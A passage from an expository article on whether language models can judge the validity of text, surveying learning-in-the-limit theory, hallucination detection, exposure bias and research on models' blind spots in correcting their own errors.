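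Theis and colleagues also consider replacing the noise with a store of training examples, each changed too slightly to notice. 99% of the samples then look real, and the loss again rises by at most 4.6 nats. But the store assigns almost no probability to unfamiliar text, so a verdict on a new text would come from the remaining component, which could be mediocre. If it were, the model would have an evaluation deficit, and how much removing it lowered the loss would depend on how often verdicts appear in the training text.

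These examples show that we can't infer good writing from a good loss, or good judgement from good writing, although nobody builds language models as mixtures like these. Theis and colleagues recommend testing a model directly on its intended task.

### From a probability to a stated verdict

The Is-It-Valid rule compares the probability of a complete text with a threshold that depends on the number of possible errors. The probability is usually easy to compute for a base model, but nobody knows the number of possible errors outside simplified examples. A person who asks a chat model "Is this correct?" gets the model's prediction of what follows that question, not the result of this rule. A perfect model would also assign the right probability to the verdict. An imperfect model may assign a sensible probability to an answer and still predict the verdict badly, particularly because verdicts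 contribute so little to the loss.

Stated verdicts do carry useful information in more recent models. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test. Each model answered a question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If it judged them inconsistent, the procedure withheld the answer. This reduced the number of wrong answers from all four models, but it also removed some correct ones, which lowers scores on tests that reward guessing.

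Checking whether two answers agree requires less than evaluating either one, because they can agree without either being true. The check also shares the probability rule's weakness, since a falsehood will pass if the model assigns it enough probability to write it twice.

### Why the order of the text matters

Kalai and Vempala note that their equivalence between scoring documents and writing them token by token holds only if one ignores limits on computation. An author can hand over a finished book one word at a time, but writing it usually takes many revisions. A real model has to compute each probability with limited resources, so the order of the text matters.

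Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are predictors not imitators* illustrates this with a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Writing an entry is easy. The author picks 83 and 97, multiplies them, and puts 8051 in front. A model that reads 8051 and has to predict 83 must find the factors. If the primes came first, it would only have to multiply. For primes $a$ and $b$ with product $n$, the two orders describe the same joint distribution:

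$$P(a,b)\,P(n \mid a,b) = P(n)\,P(a,b \mid n)$$

A perfect model of text can multiply primes and factor their product equally well. But while multiplying two well-chosen primes hundreds of digits long is easy, nobody knows a practical way to factor the product on an ordinary computer. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting a particular text takes more intelligence than producing a realistic one.

A verdict usually comes after the text it concerns, which makes judging easier when the text is a number followed by its factors. Once a model has read "8051, 83, 97", it can check the entry by multiplying 83 by 97. It may be able to do this even if it could never have found the factors.

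Yudkowsky's other example uses hashes. A hash is a short code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to turn back into the text. Suppose a model that can compute hashes reads a page that gives each hash before its text. The hash doesn't help the model predict the text, so the model gives the matching text no more probability than a similar text that doesn't match. A rule based on these probabilities can't distinguish a correct pair from an incorrect one. But if the model had to predict a verdict after the pair, it could compute the text's hash and check whether it matches the one given. If each text came before its hash, the probability rule would work too, because the model could predict the hash.

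A commenter on the essay objects that what prediction could require reveals little about what a limited model learns. People would also benefit from predicting lottery numbers perfectly, but they don't learn to do it. Yudkowsky argues that models learn to *predict* human errors, as an actress might play a person's mistakes without being prone to them. The commenter counters that the easiest way to predict a systematic error is often to reproduce the process that causes it, and that a random error is rarely worth the effort of predicting.

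This difference matters for judgement because a model that predicts an error without reproducing the faulty reasoning behind it probably has some information that distinguishes the error from the right answer, while a model that reproduces the reasoning may not. Neither the essay nor the reply offers experiments to settle which is more common, and a large model may well do both.

### Separating correctness from frequency

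A language model may give a low probability to an answer that it rates as almost certainly correct, because people rarely phrase the answer that way. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, but the first is much more common. They propose a way to remove the effect of how common each phrasing is and recover a judgement of correctness from the model's probabilities.

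Their derivation starts with an idealised rational agent that is unsure which answers to a question are right. Let $p_V(y)$ be the probability it assigns to answer $y$ being right. When someone asks for a right answer, the agent never gives one it believes to be wrong, but it may prefer some right answers to others. The probability that it gives $y$ is therefore

$$p_G(y) = p_V(y)\,a(y)$$

where $a(y)$ is the average probability of choosing $y$ in the cases where $y$ is right. If someone instead asks for a *wrong* answer, the probability of getting $y$ is

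$$p_{G'}(y) = (1 - p_V(y))\,b(y)$$

where $b(y)$ is the average probability of choosing $y$ in the cases where it is wrong. Dividing one equation by the other and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln \frac{p_V(y)}{1-p_V(y)} = \ln p_G(y) - \ln p_{G'}(y) + \ln r(y), \qquad r(y) = \frac{b(y)}{a(y)}$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds that the answer is right. Rodriguez and colleagues assume that $r$ is close to one, meaning that the agent favours a common answer about equally whether it is choosing right answers or wrong ones. We can then estimate the log-odds from how much more likely the answer is when someone asks for a right answer than when someone asks for a wrong one.

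Here is how this could work for the request "Name a noble gas", with invented probabilities:

| Answer | Probability when asked for a right answer | Probability when asked for a wrong answer | Implied probability of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.4 | 0.004 | 99% |
| Oganesson | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 99% |
| Hydrogen | 0.01 | 0.2 | 5% |

When someone asks for a right answer to "Name a noble gas", hydrogen is ten times as probable as oganesson, even though hydrogen is not a noble gas. Comparing each answer's probability under this request with its probability under a request for a wrong answer corrects the ranking, putting oganesson above hydrogen.

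Language models are not rational agents of this kind, so the researchers tested the idea on three tasks: following detailed writing instructions, writing Python code and naming members of a category. They measured how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect answer to the same prompt, where 50% is chance. On the writing instructions, using the raw probabilities of Gemma-2-9b-it, an open model from Google, the correct answer scored higher only 57.5% of the time. Subtracting the log-probability of the same answer when the model is asked for a wrong one raised this to 64.5%. Subtracting the log-probability of the answer without any question instead, which takes less computation, raised it to 81.0%.

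Both corrections also improved the ranking on the other two tasks, but they didn't always bring the scores closer to the model's stated verdicts. For code, where the researchers used the larger Gemma-4-31b-it, the correction that takes less compute lowered the correlation between scores and verdicts from 0.34 to 0.22.

The 57.5% is well below the accuracy that Is-It-Valid might suggest. Many of the incorrect answers to the writing instructions were near misses that GPT-4o mini wrote by breaking one or more of the requirements, so they were much harder to spot than random errors. The corrected scores are encouraging because they show that the probabilities contain information about correctness that the raw values obscure.

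Rodriguez and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to make their corrected scores rank answers in the same order as their stated verdicts, using correctness labels where available. They call this method FLORA. On code, the share of pairs that Gemma-4-31b-it ranked correctly rose from 72.9% to 94.2%, and the correlation between its scores and its verdicts rose from 0.22 to 0.76. Fine-tuning on labelled examples without the ranking objective gave 84.5% and 0.29. The accuracy of the verdicts did not fall in any setting tested.

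FLORA uses a model's judgement to improve its writing, so the researchers chose tasks where models already judged better than they wrote, and excluded models whose judgements were too unreliable. The results therefore don't show whether writing skill could improve poor judgement. The assumption that $r$ is close to one is also hard to check, because it depends on quantities that are impractical to compute even for simple questions. And the experiments scored fixed sets of answers, without testing whether the models' own best answers improved.

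## Can producing valid text be easier to learn than recognising it?

Kalai and colleagues describe generating valid text as harder, in a sense, than judging it. But work in an older branch of learning theory shows that when learners see only valid text, recognising it can be impossible even where producing it is easy.

The setting is a game that Mark Gold introduced in 1967. A language here is any set of strings (finite sequences of symbols), such as the grammatical sentences of English or only the true ones. An adversary and a learner both know a possibly infinite list of candidate languages $L_1, L_2, L_3, \dots$. The adversary secretly picks one of them, $K$, and shows the learner strings from $K$ one at a time. It chooses the order but must eventually show every string in $K$. The learner never sees a string marked as invalid, and nobody tells it whether its answers are right. It can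 check whether a string belongs to any given candidate, but it doesn't know which candidate is $K$.

In Gold's version, the learner guesses which candidate language is $K$ after each new string. It *identifies* $K$ in the limit if, from some step onwards, every guess is right. It doesn't have to detect when it has reached that step. Gold proved that no learner can do this in general, even for the regular languages, which a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise.

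In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which collections of languages a learner can eventually identify from valid strings alone. Each language $L$ in the collection needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of strings $T \subseteq L$ such that no other language in the collection both contains $T$ and lies entirely inside $L$. Once the learner has seen all of $T$, it can guess $L$ without the risk that the true language is a smaller one inside $L$. The learner also needs a procedure that lists each tell-tale. Few interesting infinite collections satisfy the condition.

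Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept the game but changed the learner's task. Instead of naming $K$, the learner has to produce a string from it that the adversary has not yet shown. If $S_t$ is the set of strings shown up to step $t$ and $a_t$ is the learner's output, the learner succeeds if there is some step $t^*$ with

$$a_t \in K \setminus S_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge t^*$$

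They proved that one algorithm succeeds for every countable collection of infinite languages. A collection is countable if its members fit on a numbered list, and the languages must be infinite because the learner would otherwise run out of new strings. All the languages that computer programs can recognise fit on one such list, so the theorem covers every infinite language among them.

### An example with integers

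Let the strings be integers. The language is either the set of all integers, $\mathbb{Z}$, or the set $L_n$ of all integers from $-n$ upwards, for some integer $n \ge 0$. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) uses almost the same collection of languages.

Generating is trivial because every candidate contains all the positive integers. The learner names a positive integer larger than any it has seen, and it never makes a mistake, even at the first step.

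Suppose a judge has seen a million valid numbers, the smallest of which is −60, and must decide whether −100 is valid. The language could be $L_{60}$, which excludes −100, or $\mathbb{Z}$, which includes it. The judge will eventually see −100 if it is valid, but no valid example can ever show that it is invalid.

The collection fails Angluin's condition because $\mathbb{Z}$ has no tell-tale. Any finite set of integers has a smallest member, so some $L_m$ contains the whole set, and $L_m$ is a proper subset of $\mathbb{Z}$. Each $L_n$ does have a tell-tale, the single number $-n$, because every language in the collection that contains $-n$ also contains every larger integer. If $\mathbb{Z}$ were not in the collection, the learner could identify the language from the smallest number it had seen.

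With $\mathbb{Z}$ on the list, the adversary can mislead any learner. It shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses $L_0$. The learner must eventually do this, because $K$ could be $L_0$. The adversary then shows −1 and continues with larger integers until the learner guesses $L_1$, then shows −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so $K$ is $\mathbb{Z}$, but the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often.

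Being right "in the limit" is a lenient standard because it allows early mistakes. A judge that rejects −100 until it sees −100 or a smaller number will eventually be right about −100, whatever $K$ is. The difficulty is being right about infinitely many numbers at once. If $K$ is $\mathbb{Z}$, a judge that applies this rule to every integer wrongly rejects infinitely many of them at every step. A judge that accepts everything wrongly accepts infinitely many integers when $K$ is one of the $L_n$.

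### Generating without knowing the language

The positive integers are a safe region shared by all the candidates, but many collections have no such region. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of arithmetic progressions, such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ..., each with a finite set of extra integers added. The numbers shown so far might all be extras, so no other number is certain to be valid. But the learner can take the two largest numbers shown, $i < j$, and name $j + (j - i)$. This number is always valid once the adversary has shown all the extras and moved far enough along the progression.

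The general algorithm can't simply choose the first candidate on the list that contains every example shown so far. That candidate may contain all of $K$ plus some invalid strings, in which case no valid example would ever rule it out.

To get round this, Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a candidate *critical* if it contains all the strings shown so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate that also contains them. Only finitely many candidates come before $K$, and any that lacks a string of $K$ is ruled out when that string appears. The rest all contain $K$, so $K$ eventually becomes critical. From then on, every critical candidate further down the list is a subset of $K$. At step $t$, the algorithm generates from the last critical candidate among the first $t$, so its output belongs to $K$ once $K$ is critical and among them. The algorithm never determines which candidate is $K$, or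 when its output became reliable.

### Detecting hallucinations from valid examples

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) adds a judge, called a detector, to this game. Let $G$ be the set of all strings that a language model can output. The detector receives the strings of $K$ one at a time and can check whether any particular string is in $G$. The model hallucinates if $G$ contains any string outside $K$, and the detector must eventually settle on the right answer about whether it does.

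Karbasi and colleagues prove that, for a countable collection of languages, a detector exists exactly when a learner can identify the language in the limit. A detector is easy to build from a learner that can identify $K$. The detector checks more and more strings for one that is in $G$ but not in the learner's current guess.

For the other direction, suppose a detector exists. The learner runs it on each candidate that contains every string shown so far, treating the candidate as a model's output, and guesses the first one that passes. Candidates that lack part of $K$ are ruled out when the missing strings eventually appear, and the detector rejects candidates with invalid strings, so only $K$ remains.

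In the integer example, suppose the model can output any integer. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the detector reports a hallucination, then shows −1, and continues as before. In the end $K$ is $\mathbb{Z}$ and the model has never hallucinated, but the detector has reported hallucinations infinitely often.

This result is about a model's entire output, which is much harder to judge than one answer. An overseer usually needs to judge only the text in front of it, and a judge can be right about any single string in the limit, as with −100. But the rule that achieves this rejects new valid text until someone supplies it as an example, so it is useless in practice.

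Karbasi and colleagues find that detection becomes possible for every countable collection if the adversary shows every possible string, correctly labelled as valid or invalid. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as it finds a string in $G$ that is labelled invalid, and reports none until then.

Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. The result does show that the lack of labelled errors was the obstacle. But the detector in the proof doesn't generalise. It eventually receives every possible error with a label, so it only has to look errors up. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a detector needs to judge unlabelled strings, and whether it can cope with wrong labels.

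In the integer example, one label is enough. The learner guesses $\mathbb{Z}$ until the first labelled error arrives. If the error is −101, it rules out $\mathbb{Z}$ and every $L_n$ from $L_{101}$ onwards. The learner can then guess that the lower limit is the smallest valid number it has seen, which will be right once the true lower limit appears. Other collections may need far more labels.

### The cost of breadth

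If $K$ is $\mathbb{Z}$, a generator that names only positive integers is valid but narrow, because it never produces zero or the negative integers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their algorithm may draw on ever sparser parts of $K$, and asked whether this was unavoidable.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) showed that generation runs into the difficulty of identification again if it requires full breadth, meaning that the generator can eventually produce every unseen string in $K$ and nothing else. For any collection that a learner can't identify, no generator that writes one token at a time can meet this requirement, even if an adversary's examples are replaced with any number of random samples. Without the breadth requirement, the chance that the trained generator can still produce an invalid or already seen string falls exponentially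 with the number of samples.

The reason is that a generator with full breadth could also be used to judge validity. To decide whether −100 is valid, one would only need to check whether the generator can produce it. Labelled errors remove the obstacle here too, making full breadth possible for every countable collection.

Requiring a model to be unable to produce any invalid text is very strict. Ordinary language models give every string some positive probability, so they all fail this requirement unless sampling cuts off improbable tokens.

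Looser definitions lead to different results. Charikar and Pabbaraju allow finitely many errors and count strings the generator wrote earlier towards its coverage. Even then, no generator can cover the integer collection. But they also consider a collection that consists of $\mathbb{Z}$ and every set made by removing one integer from $\mathbb{Z}$. For this collection, a generator can ignore the examples and list 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on. This covers the whole language with at most one mistake, although no learner can identify the language.

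Generators can also be broader than the original algorithm suggested. As Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) report in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei have since found an algorithm that covers at least half of $K$ for every countable collection, measured along a fixed ordering of its strings. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary may show the other half. So a generator can produce valid and reasonably broad output even where a detector is impossible.

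### Where generating is the harder task

Panigrahi and colleagues also let the generator keep making errors indefinitely, as long as they make up at most a fraction $\beta$ of the steps in the long run. For every $\beta$ above zero, they construct a collection for which a generator can achieve that error rate but no lower one. They also construct a collection for which the adversary can stop any given algorithm from ever producing a valid string. All these collections are uncountable, meaning that their languages can't be put in a numbered list, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every countable collection.

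Birthdays provide a familiar example of an uncountable collection. Suppose everyone on an endless list has an independent, random birthday, and the valid strings are the correct statements of the form "this person was born on that date". There are uncountably many ways to assign the dates, each giving a different set of valid strings. A learner that has to make a new correct statement must guess the birthday of someone it hasn't yet seen, so it never stops making errors.

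Judging is easy here, even from valid examples alone. Once the learner has seen a person's birthday, it can rule out the other 364 dates. To detect hallucinations, it checks whether the model can output any of those dates, so it finds any error about a person once that person appears in the examples. This reverses the integer example, where a valid integer doesn't rule out any smaller one.

This suggests that the lack of labelled errors should matter less for questions with one right answer than for open-ended work, where knowing one acceptable essay or program is little help in identifying unacceptable ones. None of these papers tests that prediction on language models.

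### Why Kalai and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also uses birthdays as its main example but reaches a different conclusion, mostly because of what it requires of the generator and what it gives the judge. The generator has to match the whole distribution of its training text. A generator that produces only positive integers fails to do this, as does a model that always answers "I don't know". It gives −3 a probability of zero, so its loss becomes infinite the first time −3 appears in the text. To keep the loss finite, it must give a positive probability to every negative integer that might appear, including −100, which brings back the question that producing only positive integers had avoided.

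The judge has an easier task in Is-It-Valid than in the limit theorems. In Is-It-Valid, the judge learns from labelled errors, and its score is an average over random errors. In Karbasi and colleagues' first theorem, the detector has no labelled errors, and one invalid string anywhere in the model's output changes the right answer.

Pretraining resembles the problem Kalai and colleagues study, since it penalises a model for every kind of text it fails to predict. In use, a model has more freedom, because someone who asks for a proof or a short story needs only one good answer, and the model can stick to methods and plots it handles well. A judge has to assess whatever answer it is given. Prompts limit the writer's freedom, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that generation in the limit is still possible with prompts if each prompt has arbitrarily long continuations in every candidate language.

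### From the limit to finite models

A real model has a fixed number of parameters, each stored with limited precision, so it can represent only finitely many languages. Angluin's condition holds for every finite collection of languages, so the strict impossibility results don't apply to the languages one model can represent.

Identification and generation still differ in speed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two candidates, the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings. A learner that guesses "even" until an odd-length string appears will be right in the limit. But no fixed number of examples guarantees that it is right, because the adversary can hold back the odd-length strings for any length of time. A generator can write even-length strings from the start, since they belong to both sets. For any finite collection of candidates, there is a number of examples,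 fixed in advance, after which a learner can generate without error.

Nobody arranges real text to mislead a learner, so a judge can treat a pattern's absence from its examples as evidence that the pattern is invalid. If 1% of valid strings had an odd length, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 random examples would be about 1 in 23,000, so the judge could reasonably conclude that odd-length strings are invalid. If only one valid string in a million had an odd length, a sample of 1,000 would contain none about 99.9% of the time, and the same conclusion would be unsafe. Judgement learned from valid examples should therefore be least reliable for text that is unusual but correct.

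Real corpora fall between Karbasi and colleagues' two settings. They contain some labelled errors, such as corrected forum posts, and many unlabelled ones. Unlabelled errors can harm a judge more than a generator. Suppose $K$ is $L_{100}$ and −200 appears among the valid examples by mistake. A judge that goes by the smallest number it has seen will wrongly accept every integer from −200 to −101 unless a labelled error corrects it. The generator that names ever larger positive integers is unaffected.

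## Do models miss their own errors because they were trained on other people's text?

A model trained on text with unlabelled errors has at least read those errors, but it hardly ever reads its own during pretraining or supervised fine-tuning. People or other models wrote the training text, so the model doesn't have to continue its own writing until somebody uses it. Researchers have long suspected that this makes models poor at recovering from their mistakes, and some now argue that it also keeps models from noticing them.

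### Teacher forcing and exposure bias

Suppose a training text begins "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and the model gives "Sydney" a higher probability than "Canberra". Training penalises the error, but the model still predicts the next word from the original text, which says "Canberra". Basing every prediction on the original text so far is known as teacher forcing. In use, the model continues from the words it has already written, so if it writes "Sydney", it has to continue a sentence that is already false.

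Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) described this mismatch for an older type of network in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They warned that an early mistake can put a network in a state that never occurred in training, where it is likely to make more mistakes. The mismatch is now called exposure bias.

As a remedy, they chose at random before each training prediction whether to give the network the true previous word or one it had generated itself. At first it nearly always received the true word, and as training went on it increasingly received its own. On a photo captioning task, this raised a score for overlap with human captions from 89.5 to 92.1. A network that received only its own words throughout scored 49.7, because it had trouble learning the task. When the researchers used random words in place of the network's own, the score still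 rose to 90.9. So about half of the gain came from practice with any disturbed text, rather than with the network's own mistakes.

### Do errors build up?

The mathematics of exposure bias comes from imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task, such as steering a car in a racing game, from an expert's demonstrations. Suppose that in the situations the expert meets, the learner makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. Over $T$ steps, the learner may then make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes on average, an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell that *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates.

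*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal explanation for the square. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. If the learner is completely lost from then on, it gets all $T-t+1$ remaining steps wrong, so the expected number of mistakes is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon T^2 \quad \text{for small } \epsilon T$$

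If a model makes a mistake once in a thousand steps, and every step after its first mistake is also wrong, a 100-step output will contain about 5 mistakes on average and a 200-step output about 19. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the 100-step output would average 0.1.

This is the worst case, which some problems do reach and no learning method can avoid without further assumptions. But Ross and colleagues show that the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to length if the expert can get back on track within a few steps of a mistake and the learner trains on the situations its own mistakes lead to. Their method, DAgger, runs the learner, collects the expert's choice of action in every situation the learner reached, and adds those choices to the training data. Teacher forcing on existing text has no equivalent step, because that text doesn't show how a good author would continue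 after the model's own false sentence.

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a simpler argument that became widely known. If each token is wrong with probability $e$, a text of $n$ tokens is entirely right with probability $(1-e)^n$. With a 1% error rate, that probability is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun concluded that models that write token by token are doomed on long outputs. The calculation assumes that every token is equally likely to be wrong, that errors are independent of each other, and that the model can't recover from an error.

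Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the first assumption. They divide a text into $k$ key tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge of the world, and a remainder that grammar and nearby words largely determine:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{\,n-k}$$

If only 20 of 1,000 tokens are key, each with an error rate of 1%, and the rest are never wrong, the whole text is right 82% of the time. The improvement depends on the number of key tokens, $k$, growing more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that it does, but their main evidence is that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, and a fixed share grows as fast as the text. If 9% of the 1,000 tokens are key, the whole text is right only 40% of the time, and accuracy still falls exponentially with length, though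 more slowly than if every token could be wrong. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in the formula on one benchmark.

The assumption that a model can't recover from its errors is easier to test. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) trained a transformer, the design that current language models use, on Wikipedia articles and had it continue four kinds of text: real articles, its own earlier output, real articles with the words shuffled, and random words. If errors built up, the continuations of its own output should have been noticeably worse than those of real articles. They weren't, and the model wrote fairly good text even after shuffled words.

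The researchers divided the quality of the model's continuations of real text by the quality of its continuations of its own text. A ratio above one would indicate exposure bias, and a ratio that rose with the length of the opening would indicate accumulating errors. With BLEU, which scores word sequences shared with real text, the ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 as the opening grew from 20 to 60 words. With shuffled openings instead of the model's own, it rose from 1.059 to 1.102, so the measure can detect harm from bad openings. On other measures, the model's own openings lowered quality by a percent or two.

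These scores measure whether the text reads like Wikipedia, not whether it is true. In one sample, the model continues an article about Air Vice Marshal Frank Headlam by having him fly Japanese Zero fighters in the weeks after the war. The sentence is fluent but probably false, and BLEU doesn't penalise falsehood. A model can recover its style after a mistake without correcting the mistake. Arbuzov and colleagues expect errors in key tokens to have much the same effect, with later text that is fluent but fits the wrong claim.

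### When teacher forcing prevents learning

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out that arguments about accumulating errors concern what happens while a model writes. A model could have learned to predict each next token well and still accumulate errors over a long text. A program that checked each step and backed up after a mistake might recover the right answer, if it could evaluate the steps. The paper describes a different failure, in which teacher forcing keeps the model from learning the task.

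The task uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a central node. The model reads a list of all the connections and the names of the centre and a goal at the end of one arm, then has to write the path from the centre to the goal. An easy method is to start at the goal, trace the single path back to the centre, and write it out in reverse.

Teacher forcing lets the model avoid learning this. When it predicts the third node on the path, its input already includes the correct second node, so it only has to find the connection that leads outwards from there. The same lookup works for every node except the first one after the centre, where several arms begin. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model can predict the later nodes with the shortcut,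 it learns nothing more about planning from them, and the first node alone is too little to learn from. With five arms, a model that has learned only the shortcut picks the right one a fifth of the time.

A transformer and Mamba, a network of a different design, both failed in this way on new graphs of the kind they had trained on. Training the model to predict the whole path at once, without showing it the earlier nodes, solved the problem in some settings. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this did not work consistently, but counts the remedy as further evidence that teacher forcing is at fault. The two kinds of failure can also combine. According to *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), the model makes its first error at the step it never learned, then makes more because it has no true text to continue from.

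A finished path is easy to check, because every step must appear in the list and the last node must be the goal. Training on correct paths never requires the model to do this check. After a wrong first step, the model can still follow real connections to the end of the wrong arm, so if it compares each node only with the previous one, it will find no error until the arm ends in the wrong place. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that other tasks which require looking ahead, such as writing a story, have the same structure. But their experiments cover only the artificial task, in which only one token is hard to predict.

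### From drifting to not noticing

Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* that exposure bias also keeps models from noticing their own errors. Under teacher forcing, every training example implies that all the previous steps were right. They conclude that "the model never learns to recover from failure" and continues from a flawed step as if it were sound. This is a position paper, and it doesn't test the claim. "Never" is also too strong, given how well He and colleagues' model recovered its fluency.

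Early evidence suggested that models stick to their mistakes. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Muru Zhang and colleagues found that after a model states something false, the text it writes next often agrees with it. Jie Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models struggled to improve their reasoning by reviewing it when they weren't told whether their first answer was right. Neither result shows whether models can't recognise their errors or can but don't.

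Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, a study revised in 2026, designed a test to separate these possibilities. Take the question "What is 1 + 1?" and the wrong answer "The answer is 3." In one condition, the wrong answer is part of the user's message and the model writes a reply. In the other, the same words stand at the start of the model's own reply and the model continues from there. If the model corrects the error in the first case but not in the second, it can't be for lack of knowledge. Tsui defines the blind spot as the share of this ability that disappears:

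$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

Accuracy here means how often the model reaches the right final answer. On school mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was 97.4% when the error was in the user's message and 65.5% when it was in the model's own reply, a relative drop, or blind spot, of 33%.

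Tsui tested 14 open models that do not write out long reasoning first. The questions came in three sets: 286 trivial ones, 1,313 school mathematics problems into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models had really made. The average accuracies were:

| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Error in model's reply, then "Wait" |
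|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder problems | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%, and 62.8% in a smaller test on logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects. Individual models varied widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-32B corrected 0.4%.

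The last column of the table shows the results of adding the word "Wait" after the error, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. So the models could correct most of these errors in their own replies too, but failed to start correcting them without a cue.

A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that models tend to stop once they have given an answer, as replies in training text usually do. In Tsui's example, the model stops after "The answer is 3." Adding "Wait" makes it unnatural to stop there. When the error is in the user's message, the model always writes a new reply, in which it can solve the problem afresh without having noticed the error. The test therefore measures whether a model reaches the right answer, and only indirectly whether it recognised the wrong one.

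### Examples of correction in the training data

Tsui, who traces the blind spot to the data used after pretraining, counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hmm", in eight datasets. In ordinary fine-tuning sets, the median example contained none of these words and the 95th-percentile example contained one. In two large sets of text written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning text is much longer than an ordinary reply, which must explain some of this difference. However, s1K-1.1, a small set of reasoning examples, had a median of zero, like the ordinary sets.

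A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 examples from one of the two large sets, which reduced the model's blind spot by 76.0%. Over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematics problems. It apparently learned a general habit of going back over its work.

The ratio slightly overstates the improvement, because the fine-tuned model became worse at correcting errors in the user's message on two of the three sets, which by itself lowers the measured blind spot. But most of the change comes from the model correcting more of its own errors. On school mathematics, its accuracy after an error in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, while its accuracy after an error in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. Tsui also reports that the passages of correction account for a large share of the effect,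 although the comparison text still contained some elimination of wrong options.

Models with much more training of this kind had little or no blind spot. DeepSeek fine-tuned two Llama models on 600,000 pieces of reasoning, which reduced it by 84.1% on average. The larger of the two did slightly better on mathematics when the error was in its own reply. Qwen3-32B is particularly informative because it has two modes that use the same parameters. With reasoning switched off, it recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own replies, averaged over the three sets. With reasoning switched on, it recovered from 89.4%, and adding "Wait" with reasoning off gave 79.3%. (Reinforcement learning can produce such self-checking without examples to copy.)

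### Errors the models made themselves

The models being tested had written none of the errors in the main test. Tsui also collected uncorrected errors that three small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, had made on mathematics and factual questions. When Tsui put these errors in the user's message, the models reached the right answer only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

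The samples are small, and the lowest figure has a margin of error of 3.4 points, but the results still differ sharply from those of the main test. The other 90% or so of the errors may have been beyond the models' knowledge, or the models may have noticed them but failed to find the right answer, which also counts as a failure. The test excluded any error a model had caught while writing, so the remaining ones were probably harder than average. Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on how often the models could have corrected themselves but didn't, and presents the 64.5% as specific to the controlled test, not an estimate of models' behavior in ordinary use.

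### Exposure bias, role or missing examples

Exposure bias in its original sense doesn't predict the blind spot, because it concerns the difference between other people's text and the model's own. In the main test, the model didn't write the error in either condition. To explain the gap, we have to add that replies in the fine-tuning data are nearly always correct, while users' messages often contain mistakes. Errors are then out of distribution only when they appear in replies.

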